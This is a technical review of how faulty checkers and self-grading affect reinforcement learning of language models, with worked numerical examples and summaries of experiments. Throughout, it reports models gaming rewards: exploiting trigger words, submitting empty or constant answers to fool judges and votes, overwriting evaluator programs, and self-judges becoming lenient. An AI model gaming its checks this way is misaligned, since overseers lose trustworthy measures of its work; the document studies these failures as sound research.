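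### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, a formula can remove the average distortion. Cai and colleagues propose two such corrections. The backward correction replaces the reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, so that $J$ is 0.7. An accepted attempt gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets about −0.14. A truly correct attempt averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. A truly wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0. These averages match the rewards that a perfect checker would give. But the correction divides by $J$, so a nearly useless checker makes the rewards huge and training unstable.

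The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. With the same checker, it multiplies each accepted attempt's contribution to the update by 0.2 and each rejected attempt's by −0.8. These multipliers average zero for correct attempts and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training still moves away from wrong answers. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by having TinyV recheck a random sample of answers a rule-based checker had rejected.

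Neither correction works if a developer applies it before GRPO standardises the rewards. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and standardising undoes both changes, so the scores are unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore skip standardising and use the corrected values directly. The correction also adds no information about individual attempts, because two accepted attempts get the same value even if one is right and the other is wrong. Egashira and colleagues say the correction is effectively a change in the learning rate.

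Cai and colleagues also tested noise that violates their assumptions. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier formats, such as decimals. $J$ was positive for both kinds of format, but without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still fell from an average of 20.3% to 17.6% on six mathematical benchmarks. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. These gains warrant some caution, because a related Qwen model improved a great deal even with random rewards. With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction added only one to three points.

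El Mansouri and colleagues tried a similar correction with existing reward models whose error rates they had estimated from data. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

The forward correction failed when Zhu and Kang tested it on wrong reference answers, even when they gave it the true error rates. Only rechecking the reference answers worked. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable error.

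### A trick that always passes

Suppose a checker accepts correct work 70% of the time and rejects all ordinary mistakes, but always accepts a certain trick. At the start, 10% of the learner's attempts are correct, 1% use the trick and the rest are ordinary mistakes. Each round, the learner trains on the accepted attempts and then imitates them exactly:

| Rounds completed | Correct | Trick | Attempts the checker accepts |
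|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 74% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 7 | 45% | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 22% | 78% | 93% |

The first round appears very successful. After that, each round keeps all of the tricks but only 70% of the correct work, so the ratio of tricks to correct attempts grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Tricks start out a tenth as common as correct attempts, and $1.43^7$ is about 12, so they outnumber correct attempts after seven rounds. The acceptance rate is usually all that a developer can see, and it rises throughout.

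Before training, this checker accepts 1 in 90 wrong attempts, so its $J$ is about 0.69. After one round, every remaining wrong attempt uses the trick, so the false-positive rate is 100% and $J$ is −0.3, even though the checker itself hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues' rule about the sign of $J$ still holds at each moment of training, but a value measured at the start doesn't predict what happens later.

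The checker's false negatives also matter, although they never reward incorrect work. If it accepted 95% of correct work instead of 70%, the trick would need 45 rounds to overtake correct work, and a developer who stopped after a few rounds might never notice the trick.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied this kind of error under controlled conditions. They chose long sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can mark them without error. They then added a known fault to the checker used for training and measured the model's true success separately. The main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which they trained for 500 steps with a close relative of GRPO. These are the shares of 500 new problems that the models got right on a single attempt:

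| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
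| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and the formatting fault mostly slowed learning without much changing the level the models reached. But the OLMo model finished well behind when the checker rejected half of its right answers. With the formatting fault, the models learned to avoid the mark.

When the checker accepted near misses, true success rose and then plateaued. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every attempt, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. Some of the gain probably came from less random output, because the untrained Qwen model already got 53.3% right when the researchers lowered its sampling temperature.

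A checker that makes fewer mistakes can do more damage to training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with checkers that accepted them only above it or only below it. The one-sided checkers made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. They probably teach the model to guess consistently too high or too low, because the right answer is no longer in the middle of the accepted range.

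The word "python" caused a collapse because the models, instead of inserting the word and then doing the sum properly, learned to write Python code that they could not run and made up its output. For the sum above, one model produced −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637. With "Certainly", the models mostly put the word at the start of their answer and then did the arithmetic correctly. The checker accepted such answers whether or not the arithmetic was right, so training did not push the models to get better or worse at it.

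To measure this difference, the researchers used the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They scored a sample of attempts with the true checker, in the same way as GRPO, and averaged the scores of those that contained the trigger. The result is positive if attempts with the trigger are more often right than others, and negative if they are more often wrong. They calculated it for three-word phrases that the model already used, then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted anything containing that phrase. Four cases show the pattern:

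| Phrase | Share of attempts at the start | Conditional advantage | True success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by" is part of the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was about equally bad for accuracy but less than half as common. It did no harm, because correct answers without the phrase earned the same reward and displaced it before the model came to rely on it. This is good evidence that starting conditions can decide the outcome. Two faults that look about equally harmful in a sample of attempts can lead to 2% or 89%, depending partly on how often the model triggers them early in training.

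The effect of a checker fault also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault tied to that word had no effect on it. But the fault tied to "Certainly" made it plateau at a much lower level than the base models, and accepting near misses usually made it collapse. The larger, 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse.

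A trick also has to pass the checker reliably to make training collapse. When "python" passed only 80% of the time, training was very slow but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it. Similarly, when the checker accepted any answer of a certain length, the models had trouble hitting that length, and most runs were only delayed.

False negatives were much less dangerous, even in an extreme case. Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every answer in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. OLMo kept answering in English but added repetitive words that confused the language-detection software. A model can learn to get around a checker that rejects correct answers, as long as some correct answers get through. If the checker rejects every answer on a subject, the model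 learns nothing about that subject.

### How often to use a trusted checker

A developer may have an accurate checker that is too expensive to use all the time. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating a perfect checker with the faulty one. When the fault caused a plateau, they needed the perfect checker on only one step in ten for progress to be delayed rather than stopped. With the "python" fault, one step in ten only slowed the collapse a little, and they needed the perfect checker on every second step to prevent it.

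In most cases, the models went on using the trigger even when this worked. They learned to include it in correct answers, so the faulty checker accepted every attempt and gave all attempts in a group the same reward. The models therefore learned only from the steps with the perfect checker, which explains why the plateaus turned into delays. Half or more of the computation was wasted, and the models would still pass the faulty checker if they stopped solving the problems.

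*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* mentions a similar result by Beigi and colleagues. When they trained with a true reward, the exploitation rate fell to 3%, but the model kept the ability to exploit.

### Judges that learners exploit

The faults in these experiments were artificial, but language models used as judges have real faults that work in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that many judges accept a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. When Gupta and Joshi used one of these judges for training, 94.26% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

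Li and colleagues trained a model on math problems ten times, changing only the random seed, with a judge that answered yes or no. Five of the ten runs collapsed. In most of these, the model learned to submit empty answers within about 170 steps. An empty answer is a good way to trick the judge because it is easy to produce and is the same for every problem. The other five runs did not collapse, which suggests that early luck matters a great deal, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

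Other checkers that rely on trained models have also failed in training. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, which accepts a lone opening brace, worked well until about step 450, when its rewards began to diverge from the model's true success. When Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to grade whole answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. In a study that planted eight biases in a judge, models took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely connected with the task took longer to exploit.

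A period without cheating during training is weak evidence of safety. Wu and Tang studied models that could overwrite the program that evaluated them. At first the models failed to overwrite it and went back to solving the problems, but later they tried again and succeeded. Phi-4-mini ended up cheating on 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

Better judges help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Plesner and colleagues got a best reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, although random noise had done little harm in their experiments. Treating 92% as a safe level would still be risky, because the checker in the worked example judged 96% of the initial attempts correctly.

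### Leaky tests that did little harm

Training on a real but faulty test suite can also turn out well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two ways of rewarding Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP programming tasks. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps, and everything else was identical. The main analysis and the largest difference that would still count as small were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before the results existed.

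The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, however, the models trained with those tests scored only 0.20 points below the comparison models. The upper limit on the plausible gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin set in advance. Both sets of models improved on the starting model. The gap also stayed within that margin in similar experiments with two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

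Over all of training, the original tests accepted 2,821 programs that the larger suite rejected. An audit found that nearly half of these (47.57%, weighted by how often they occurred) were wrong, and that the larger suite had rejected the rest because of its own faults. The share of programs that passed only the original tests was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and did not grow, and the untrained models wrote the same wrong programs.

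The difference from the exploited judges probably comes from the kind of mistake. An empty answer fools a judge on every problem, so training on one that was accepted makes the next one more likely. A wrong program that passes three weak tests is wrong in a way specific to its task, and learning to write it doesn't help with the next task. The wrong programs were also real attempts to solve the tasks. The audit found 55 different programs in the largest group of them and no sign of a shared trick.

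These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training. The experiment can't rule out that a more capable model might learn to recognise thin test suites in general and write only what they check, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when Rajan asked it to. It does suggest a precaution that takes little compute. Before training, each task got a leakiness score based on how many of 16 programs from the untrained model passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This score predicted quite well where false positives would occur during training (rank correlation 0.80), so a developer could use it to repair the worst tests first.

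### Misbehaviour beyond the task

A model that learns to exploit its checker may also start to behave badly elsewhere. A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat for reward can lead a model to act against its developers' intentions (misalignment) in a broad range of situations. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* attributes this effect to the model treating what it does as cheating. Wrong programs that pass a thin test suite by accident don't involve a model that sees itself as cheating, so they may be less dangerous in this respect too, but the experiment didn't test that.

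## When the model grades itself

Without an answer key or a test suite, a developer can let the learner supply the verdicts. There are three common ways to do this:

- In a majority vote, the model attempts a question many times and its most common answer counts as correct.
- With a confidence reward, an attempt earns more if the model gave its words a high probability.
- With the model as judge, the model reads an attempt and decides whether it is right.

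A pseudo-label is an answer that training treats as correct although no trusted source has confirmed it. If pseudo-labels worked well from the first round, a weak learner could select among its own attempts, and outside checkers would matter much less. Majority voting is the most serious challenge to the need for outside checkers. It has produced large gains, and it adds almost no computation because GRPO already samples many attempts per question.

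### What more votes can fix

Voting helps because correct attempts at a question agree with one another, while wrong ones often differ. It can fail because the sample is too small to show which answer the model is most likely to give, or because that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these two failures separately.

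More attempts solve only the first problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, the majority is right in about 68% of votes with 5 attempts, 88% with 33 and 98% with 101. If the model is right 40% of the time, those figures become 32%, 12% and 2%, so extra attempts make the wrong label more likely. Wang and colleagues point out that a model generally can't detect this without outside supervision, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

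When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. A model that is right 15% of the time will usually pick the right label if no single wrong answer reaches 15%. Self-selection can therefore work even when the base success rate is low, as long as the right answer is the most common one.

Training then strengthens whichever answer is ahead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If a share $p$ of the attempts give the majority answer, and a round of training runs until it reaches its optimum, the new share is

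$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not it is right. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a wrong answer leads the right one by 40% to 30%:

| Rounds | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 3% |
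| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the right answer had started with 40%, the same change in the numbers would be a success. Each step of real training moves only part of the way, but in the same direction.

At the start, a set of 32 attempts would almost certainly have included the correct minority answer. After five rounds, it would include that answer only about 15% of the time, so even a perfect checker introduced then would usually find nothing to accept. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises voting for discarding every answer except the most common, since the majority can reflect a systematic bias on hard problems.

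He and colleagues prove that training converges on the initial majority answer, provided that each update strengthens this answer and that the majority never changes. The second condition is reasonable when training on a single question. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward, and the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. But training on many questions at once can improve the model's general method and so change the majority on some of them. This possibility, which the theorem excludes, is the main reason to expect more from voting than the table suggests.

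### TTRL and its surprisingly accurate rewards

The best evidence for voting comes from *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained models on benchmark questions without showing them the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, the model wrote 64 attempts, and the most common answer became the label. They then used GRPO to train the model on 32 of those attempts, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

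Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where it came close to the same model trained with the true answers. On AMC, another set of contest problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points higher after training than its own majority vote had before training. It could not have passed that level by only learning to repeat its initial majority answers, but the majority vote also improved during training.

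The AIME result is the most puzzling, because the initial labels were mostly wrong. Only 37% of them matched the true answer, yet 92% of the rewards were what a perfect checker would have given. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and eight attempts give 7, 7, 12, 3, 9, 15, 20 and 31. The vote chooses 7:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward from the vote | Reward from a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
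| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 9, 15, 20, 31 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are correct because those attempts gave other wrong answers. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It happened often on AIME because the untrained model's wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of its outputs.

The correct zeros still don't help the model find 12, because the attempt that answered 12 also gets a zero, the same reward as 3 and 31. GRPO makes both 7s more likely, although they are wrong, and every other attempt less likely, including the right one. On this question, the vote has a $J$ of about −0.29, because it accepts none of the successes and two of the seven failures.

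The 92% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. The model got about 13% of its attempts right, so a checker that rejected everything would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Zuo and colleagues remark that weaker models may get more accurate rewards from voting, which is true mostly because weaker models produce more wrong answers to reject.

The rewards' high accuracy can also disappear during training. If the model learns to answer 7 every time, all eight attempts match the wrong label and are wrongly rewarded. The label is no worse than before, but when the wrong answers varied, those that didn't match it correctly went unrewarded.

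The useful information probably came from the 37% of questions with correct labels, where the vote is a perfect checker, with a $J$ of 1. Skills the model learns there, such as careful algebra, can carry over to other questions, but learning to write 7 on one problem doesn't help on the next. The accidental passes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* were fairly harmless for the same reason. A weak learner can therefore select well enough to improve if it is right on enough questions and its mistakes have little in common.

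Some of the gain may have nothing to do with voting. Random rewards raised the same Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500:

| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 25.9% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy after training | 71.2% | 39.2% |
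| Average length before (tokens) | 2,339 | 1,751 |
| Average length after (tokens) | 624 | 985 |

Before training, the model did barely better on the easiest problems than on the hardest, so something other than mathematical ability was probably holding it back. It wrote very long answers to easy problems, and the limit was 3,072 tokens, so many may have been cut off. An attempt that never reaches a readable answer can't match the majority, so rewarding agreement with the majority also teaches a model to finish its answers. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on hard problems to a lack of prior knowledge, which is also plausible.

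The results on other model families are harder to dismiss. Random rewards had done little for Llama models, but Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The gains were less dependable when a model had almost no ability to begin with, as with Mistral-Nemo, which fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

### Gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same reward but tested the model on questions it had not trained on. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from old AIME papers, and 17,398 from DAPO, which consists mostly of competition problems. For comparison, they also trained it with the true answers.

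On MATH and AIME, training with voting matched the best performance of training with true answers. On DAPO, the two runs improved together at first, but the voting run peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other run's final performance. Its accuracy then collapsed just as its voting reward rose sharply, while the run with true answers kept improving. By step 1,200, the model trained with voting was writing incoherent text and answering 1 to every question.

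Answering 1 to every question is an optimal strategy under the reward, because every vote is then unanimous and every attempt earns full marks. A constant answer triggers an exploitable error on every question, like the empty answers that fooled language-model judges. A developer can't find and repair a fixed fault in the vote, because the model creates the fault by changing how it answers.

The model may still know how to do the mathematics when this happens. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained by voting. The model correctly simplified a fraction to 109/33 and added the numerator and denominator to get 142, as the question asked, but in the next sentence it gave 0 as its final answer.

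Performance on MATH held up for longer, but it also collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues trained for more than two passes through the data. They repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from a newer series, and its performance also collapsed on DAPO.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO dataset with five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, and tuned four settings for these rewards, including the sampling temperature and the KL penalty. In nearly every run, performance rose and then fell. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps (roughly four passes through the data).

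The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Repetition |
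| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003, so the easiest way for the model to increase its reward is to write less. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but lets the model increase its reward by repeating itself, because once it has started to repeat, the next word is easy to predict and each repetition raises the average. The model can exploit either formula without being wrong about anything, because these rewards don't depend on whether the answer is right.

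### The starting model

How long the good phase lasts depends heavily on the model. He and colleagues trained four models on DAPO with majority voting and tracked the share of rewards that a perfect checker would also have given. This share stayed above 80% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. For a Qwen model of the same size without that training, it was close to zero by step 200. The base Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version failed later.

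This supports the idea that a weak learner judges its own work poorly, but the test is indirect. The stronger models had probably also learned to produce readable answers, which made the votes cleaner from the start.

He et al. used the collapse to compare models. They trained seven models by voting and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards were correct. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, so training candidates until they collapse could help a developer choose between them. This took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training runs would have needed. He et al. say the method requires no true answers, but that can't be quite right, because the measure compares the rewards with those the true answers would give. Seven models are also a small sample.

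### Why small sets of questions are safer

TTRL avoided this collapse, probably because its question sets were small; AIME 2024, for example, has only 30 problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the vote. The results for 32 and 512 problems each held across three random seeds.

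Shafayat et al. attribute this to the loss of the training signal. With few questions, the model soon settles on one answer to each. Every vote is then unanimous, and training has nothing left to change. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which the model still disagrees with itself, and giving the same answer to every question is one way to end that disagreement. He et al. suggest a compatible explanation, which is that the model memorises a small set without changing its general behaviour. They found that the model's output probabilities had moved about twice as far from the starting model with 512 problems as with 32.

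Even stable training can make the model firmly wrong about particular questions, and in test-time training those are the questions someone wants answered. Shafayat and colleagues found that after training on a test set, the model gave the same answer to nearly every question each time it was sampled. A majority vote after training was only modestly more accurate than one without training, so a user able to sample 32 answers could get most of the benefit from voting alone.

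In an extreme case, He and colleagues also picked 32 problems on which the untrained model had a clear majority for a wrong answer, then trained it on them, using majority votes as labels. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC problems. In a related experiment, training on single problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two other problems.

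They conclude that self-grading can be safe even when the model starts out wrong. But if nearly all the labels were wrong, the improvement can't have come from the model learning which answers were right. It may have come from tidier formatting or a more consistent style, as in the experiments with random rewards. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would help to show this. The two corrected problems are also weak evidence, because the model had learned to solve the same two when it trained on them directly, so it was evidently already close to solving them.

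### Ways to delay the collapse

Since the model can manipulate a vote by changing its answers, one remedy is to fix the labels before training. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every question, stored those labels and trained against them. A constant answer of 1 then gets no reward unless the stored label happens to be 1. The training was stable, and the results were about as good as with fresh votes. This result counts against the claim in *TTRL* that continually updated labels are one of the main reasons the method works, at least for the larger Qwen model in this test.

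They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. This prevented the collapse for three passes through the data and worked about as well as training on the whole set with true answers. It also worked when they picked the easy problems by how strongly the model's votes agreed, which requires no answer key. The voting reward quickly reached about 0.9 on these problems, which left little to learn and little pressure to exploit the reward. The researchers expect that longer training could still end in collapse.

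Early stopping is the simplest remedy. A small set of problems with known answers, about 1% of the DAPO dataset, was enough to show when performance peaked. This reintroduces a trusted signal, but only for deciding when to stop.

*Co-rewarding* combines two other ideas. In the first, the model answers each question and a rephrased version of it, and the vote on one version supplies the label for the other. In the second, a teacher model, which is a slowly moving average of the learner, votes on the labels. During training, the teacher's update rate falls from 1% of the difference between the two models per step to 0.01%. At that final rate, the teacher would need nearly 7,000 steps to move halfway towards a fixed learner.

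These are the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems:

| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| True answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% | 20.6% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Self-certainty | 44.8% | 68.4% | 35.4% | 8.9% |
| Token-level entropy | 82.8% | 76.6% | 43.4% | 12.8% |
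| Rephrased questions | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| Both | 90.5% | 79.2% | 49.0% | 15.1% |

Training with the slow teacher produced a higher score on GSM8K than training with true answers. Zhang and colleagues emphasize results like this, but much of the improvement was probably in how the model presented its answers, because the untrained model scored far worse on GSM8K than on the harder MATH-500. True answers were clearly better on the other three tests, and on AIME the best self-graded run achieved about two-thirds of the gain from true answers.

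Rephrasing alone still ended in collapse on DAPO, which makes sense because a model that answers 1 to both versions of a question gets full marks. It also relied on some outside help, since a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrased the questions. The slow teacher stayed stable in all the experiments. A constant answer gets no reward until the teacher gives it too, and the teacher changes too slowly for the learner to benefit from a sudden shift. Freezing the teacher gave somewhat lower scores on most tests, so letting the labels improve helped to some extent. A slow teacher can still pass on a mistake it had from the start.

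Other methods treat close votes with more caution. GRPO on its own does the opposite, because it scores each accepted attempt higher when fewer are accepted. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise only penalises unlikely answers. Wang and colleagues' method makes gentler updates when the votes are split, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Neither method can deal with a popular wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer gains votes from round to round, and proposes checking answers with an outside tool.

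### The model as judge

A judge can in principle choose a correct answer that would lose a vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups a model's attempts by their final answers, takes one attempt from each group and summarises its reasoning. The model then compares the summaries and chooses the most plausible. Each answer is considered once, however often it appears, and the paper reports substantially more accurate labels than with voting. However, the choice depends on the model's ability to recognise good reasoning, which Song and colleagues found to be poor or absent in small models.

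Self-grading works better when the task is easy to check. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the number puzzle Countdown. Each model wrote an arithmetic expression and then judged whether it reached the target. Both did much better than when trained with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model learned to produce wrong answers that were judged correct, but accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

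The result depended on the model's starting ability. The basic 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with one wording of the judging prompt and failed with another. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. He et al. classify this method as an external reward, because an arithmetic answer is correct or incorrect regardless of how the model judges it. That classification is generous, since a calculator would give the same verdicts throughout training, whereas this judge changes along with the learner.

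A judge that changes with the learner can become more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL*, one shared model generated answers and judged them. It came to approve nearly everything, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by about 19 points. When the same parameters generate and judge answers, training can raise the approval rate by improving the answers or by lowering the standard. Lowering the standard is often easier, because one change affects every task. The standard is harder to lower in Countdown, because each verdict depends on a short calculation.

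### When the model also writes the tasks

*R-Zero* gives the model even more control, since no person writes the questions or the answers. One copy of a model proposes mathematical questions, another tries to solve them, and a majority vote among the solver's answers supplies the labels. The proposer gets the most reward for questions on which the solver's confidence is about 50%, and it loses reward for repeating itself. This is meant to keep the questions difficult enough to be useful as the solver improves.

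The developers estimate that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. One reason is that the questions got harder, so the solver made more mistakes. Another is probably the proposer's reward, which favours questions that split the vote, where the majority answer is least reliable. Wang and colleagues treat such questions with the most caution.

Questions that split the solver's votes are still useful, because GRPO provides no training signal when the vote is unanimous and the strongest signal when about half the attempts earn a reward. A solver that grades itself therefore gets its strongest training signal from the questions on which its labels are least reliable. With an outside checker, a question that the solver gets right half the time is just as informative, but its label doesn't depend on the solver's votes.

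## Starting from a few labelled successes

A developer who can't afford to label a whole training set can usually still afford some trusted labels. How much they help a loop that is just starting depends on what the developer buys:

- A worked demonstration is a complete successful attempt, including the reasoning. By imitating it, the learner can begin to produce attempts of a kind that it never produced before.
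- A task with a known answer gives the checker something to compare attempts with. The learner can try the task any number of times and get a fairly reliable verdict on every try.
- A human verdict settles whether one particular attempt succeeded. People can give verdicts even when a task has no single right answer, as with an essay, but a verdict on one attempt doesn't cover the next.

A known answer can be used to check many attempts at the same problem, while a human verdict covers only one attempt. In one of the experiments below, eight known answers were enough to judge about 254,000 attempts. A person spending a minute on each attempt would need more than two years of full-time work to judge that many, so developers often use human verdicts to train a checker instead.

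Checking against a known answer gives the learner nothing to train on until it reaches that answer. Demonstrations can get it started, and STaR's rationalization makes them from known answers. But the learner also picks up faults in the demonstrations, as happened with the few cheating examples in the *Countdown-Code* seed set.

### Eight training problems

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on as few as eight problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. Each of the 496 training steps used eight copies of every problem. The model made eight attempts at each copy, and a program checked its answers against the correct ones.

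The researchers wanted to know how long the reward keeps rising. They count training as saturated from the first step at which the average reward comes within 1% of its highest value in the run. These are the gains up to that step, in points, after training on eight mathematical problems:

| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +18.7 | +10.5 |
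| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +12.7 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +3.9 |

Training beyond saturation added at most 1.5 points on MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model whose reward rises slowly is learning methods that carry over to other problems, while one whose reward rises quickly is memorising the answers to the eight training problems. They report that the Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

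The table supports this only loosely. The general Qwen model saturated much sooner than the mathematical one but still gained slightly more on MATH-500. The researchers also used an instruction-tuned Llama model, because the base version did not reliably follow the answer format. The Qwen models were base models, so they may have had more to gain from simply learning how to present an answer.

At the step where the eight-problem run stopped improving, models trained on 2,048 problems did no better on average on the mathematical tests. The comparison leaves out any later gains from the larger set. For Llama, it was made at step 55, when the larger run had hardly begun.

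Before any training, the researchers had each model attempt every candidate problem 16 times and removed the problems it never or always solved. They then grouped the rest by number of successes and took one problem from each group in turn, starting with the hardest. If no group was empty, a set of eight had one problem that the model had solved once, one it had solved twice, and so on up to eight times, for an average success rate of about 28%.

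This filter excludes the hardest part of starting a loop, which is learning from problems the model rarely solves. A problem with a 1% success rate has an 85% chance of producing no success in 16 attempts, so the filter would have removed most such problems. The smaller models solved none of the graph puzzles, and the researchers replaced them with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters for that subject. The results therefore provide little evidence about a learner that mostly fails. The filter also requires the answer to every candidate problem, including the ones it removes, so the experiments reduce the size of the training set but not the number of labels needed.

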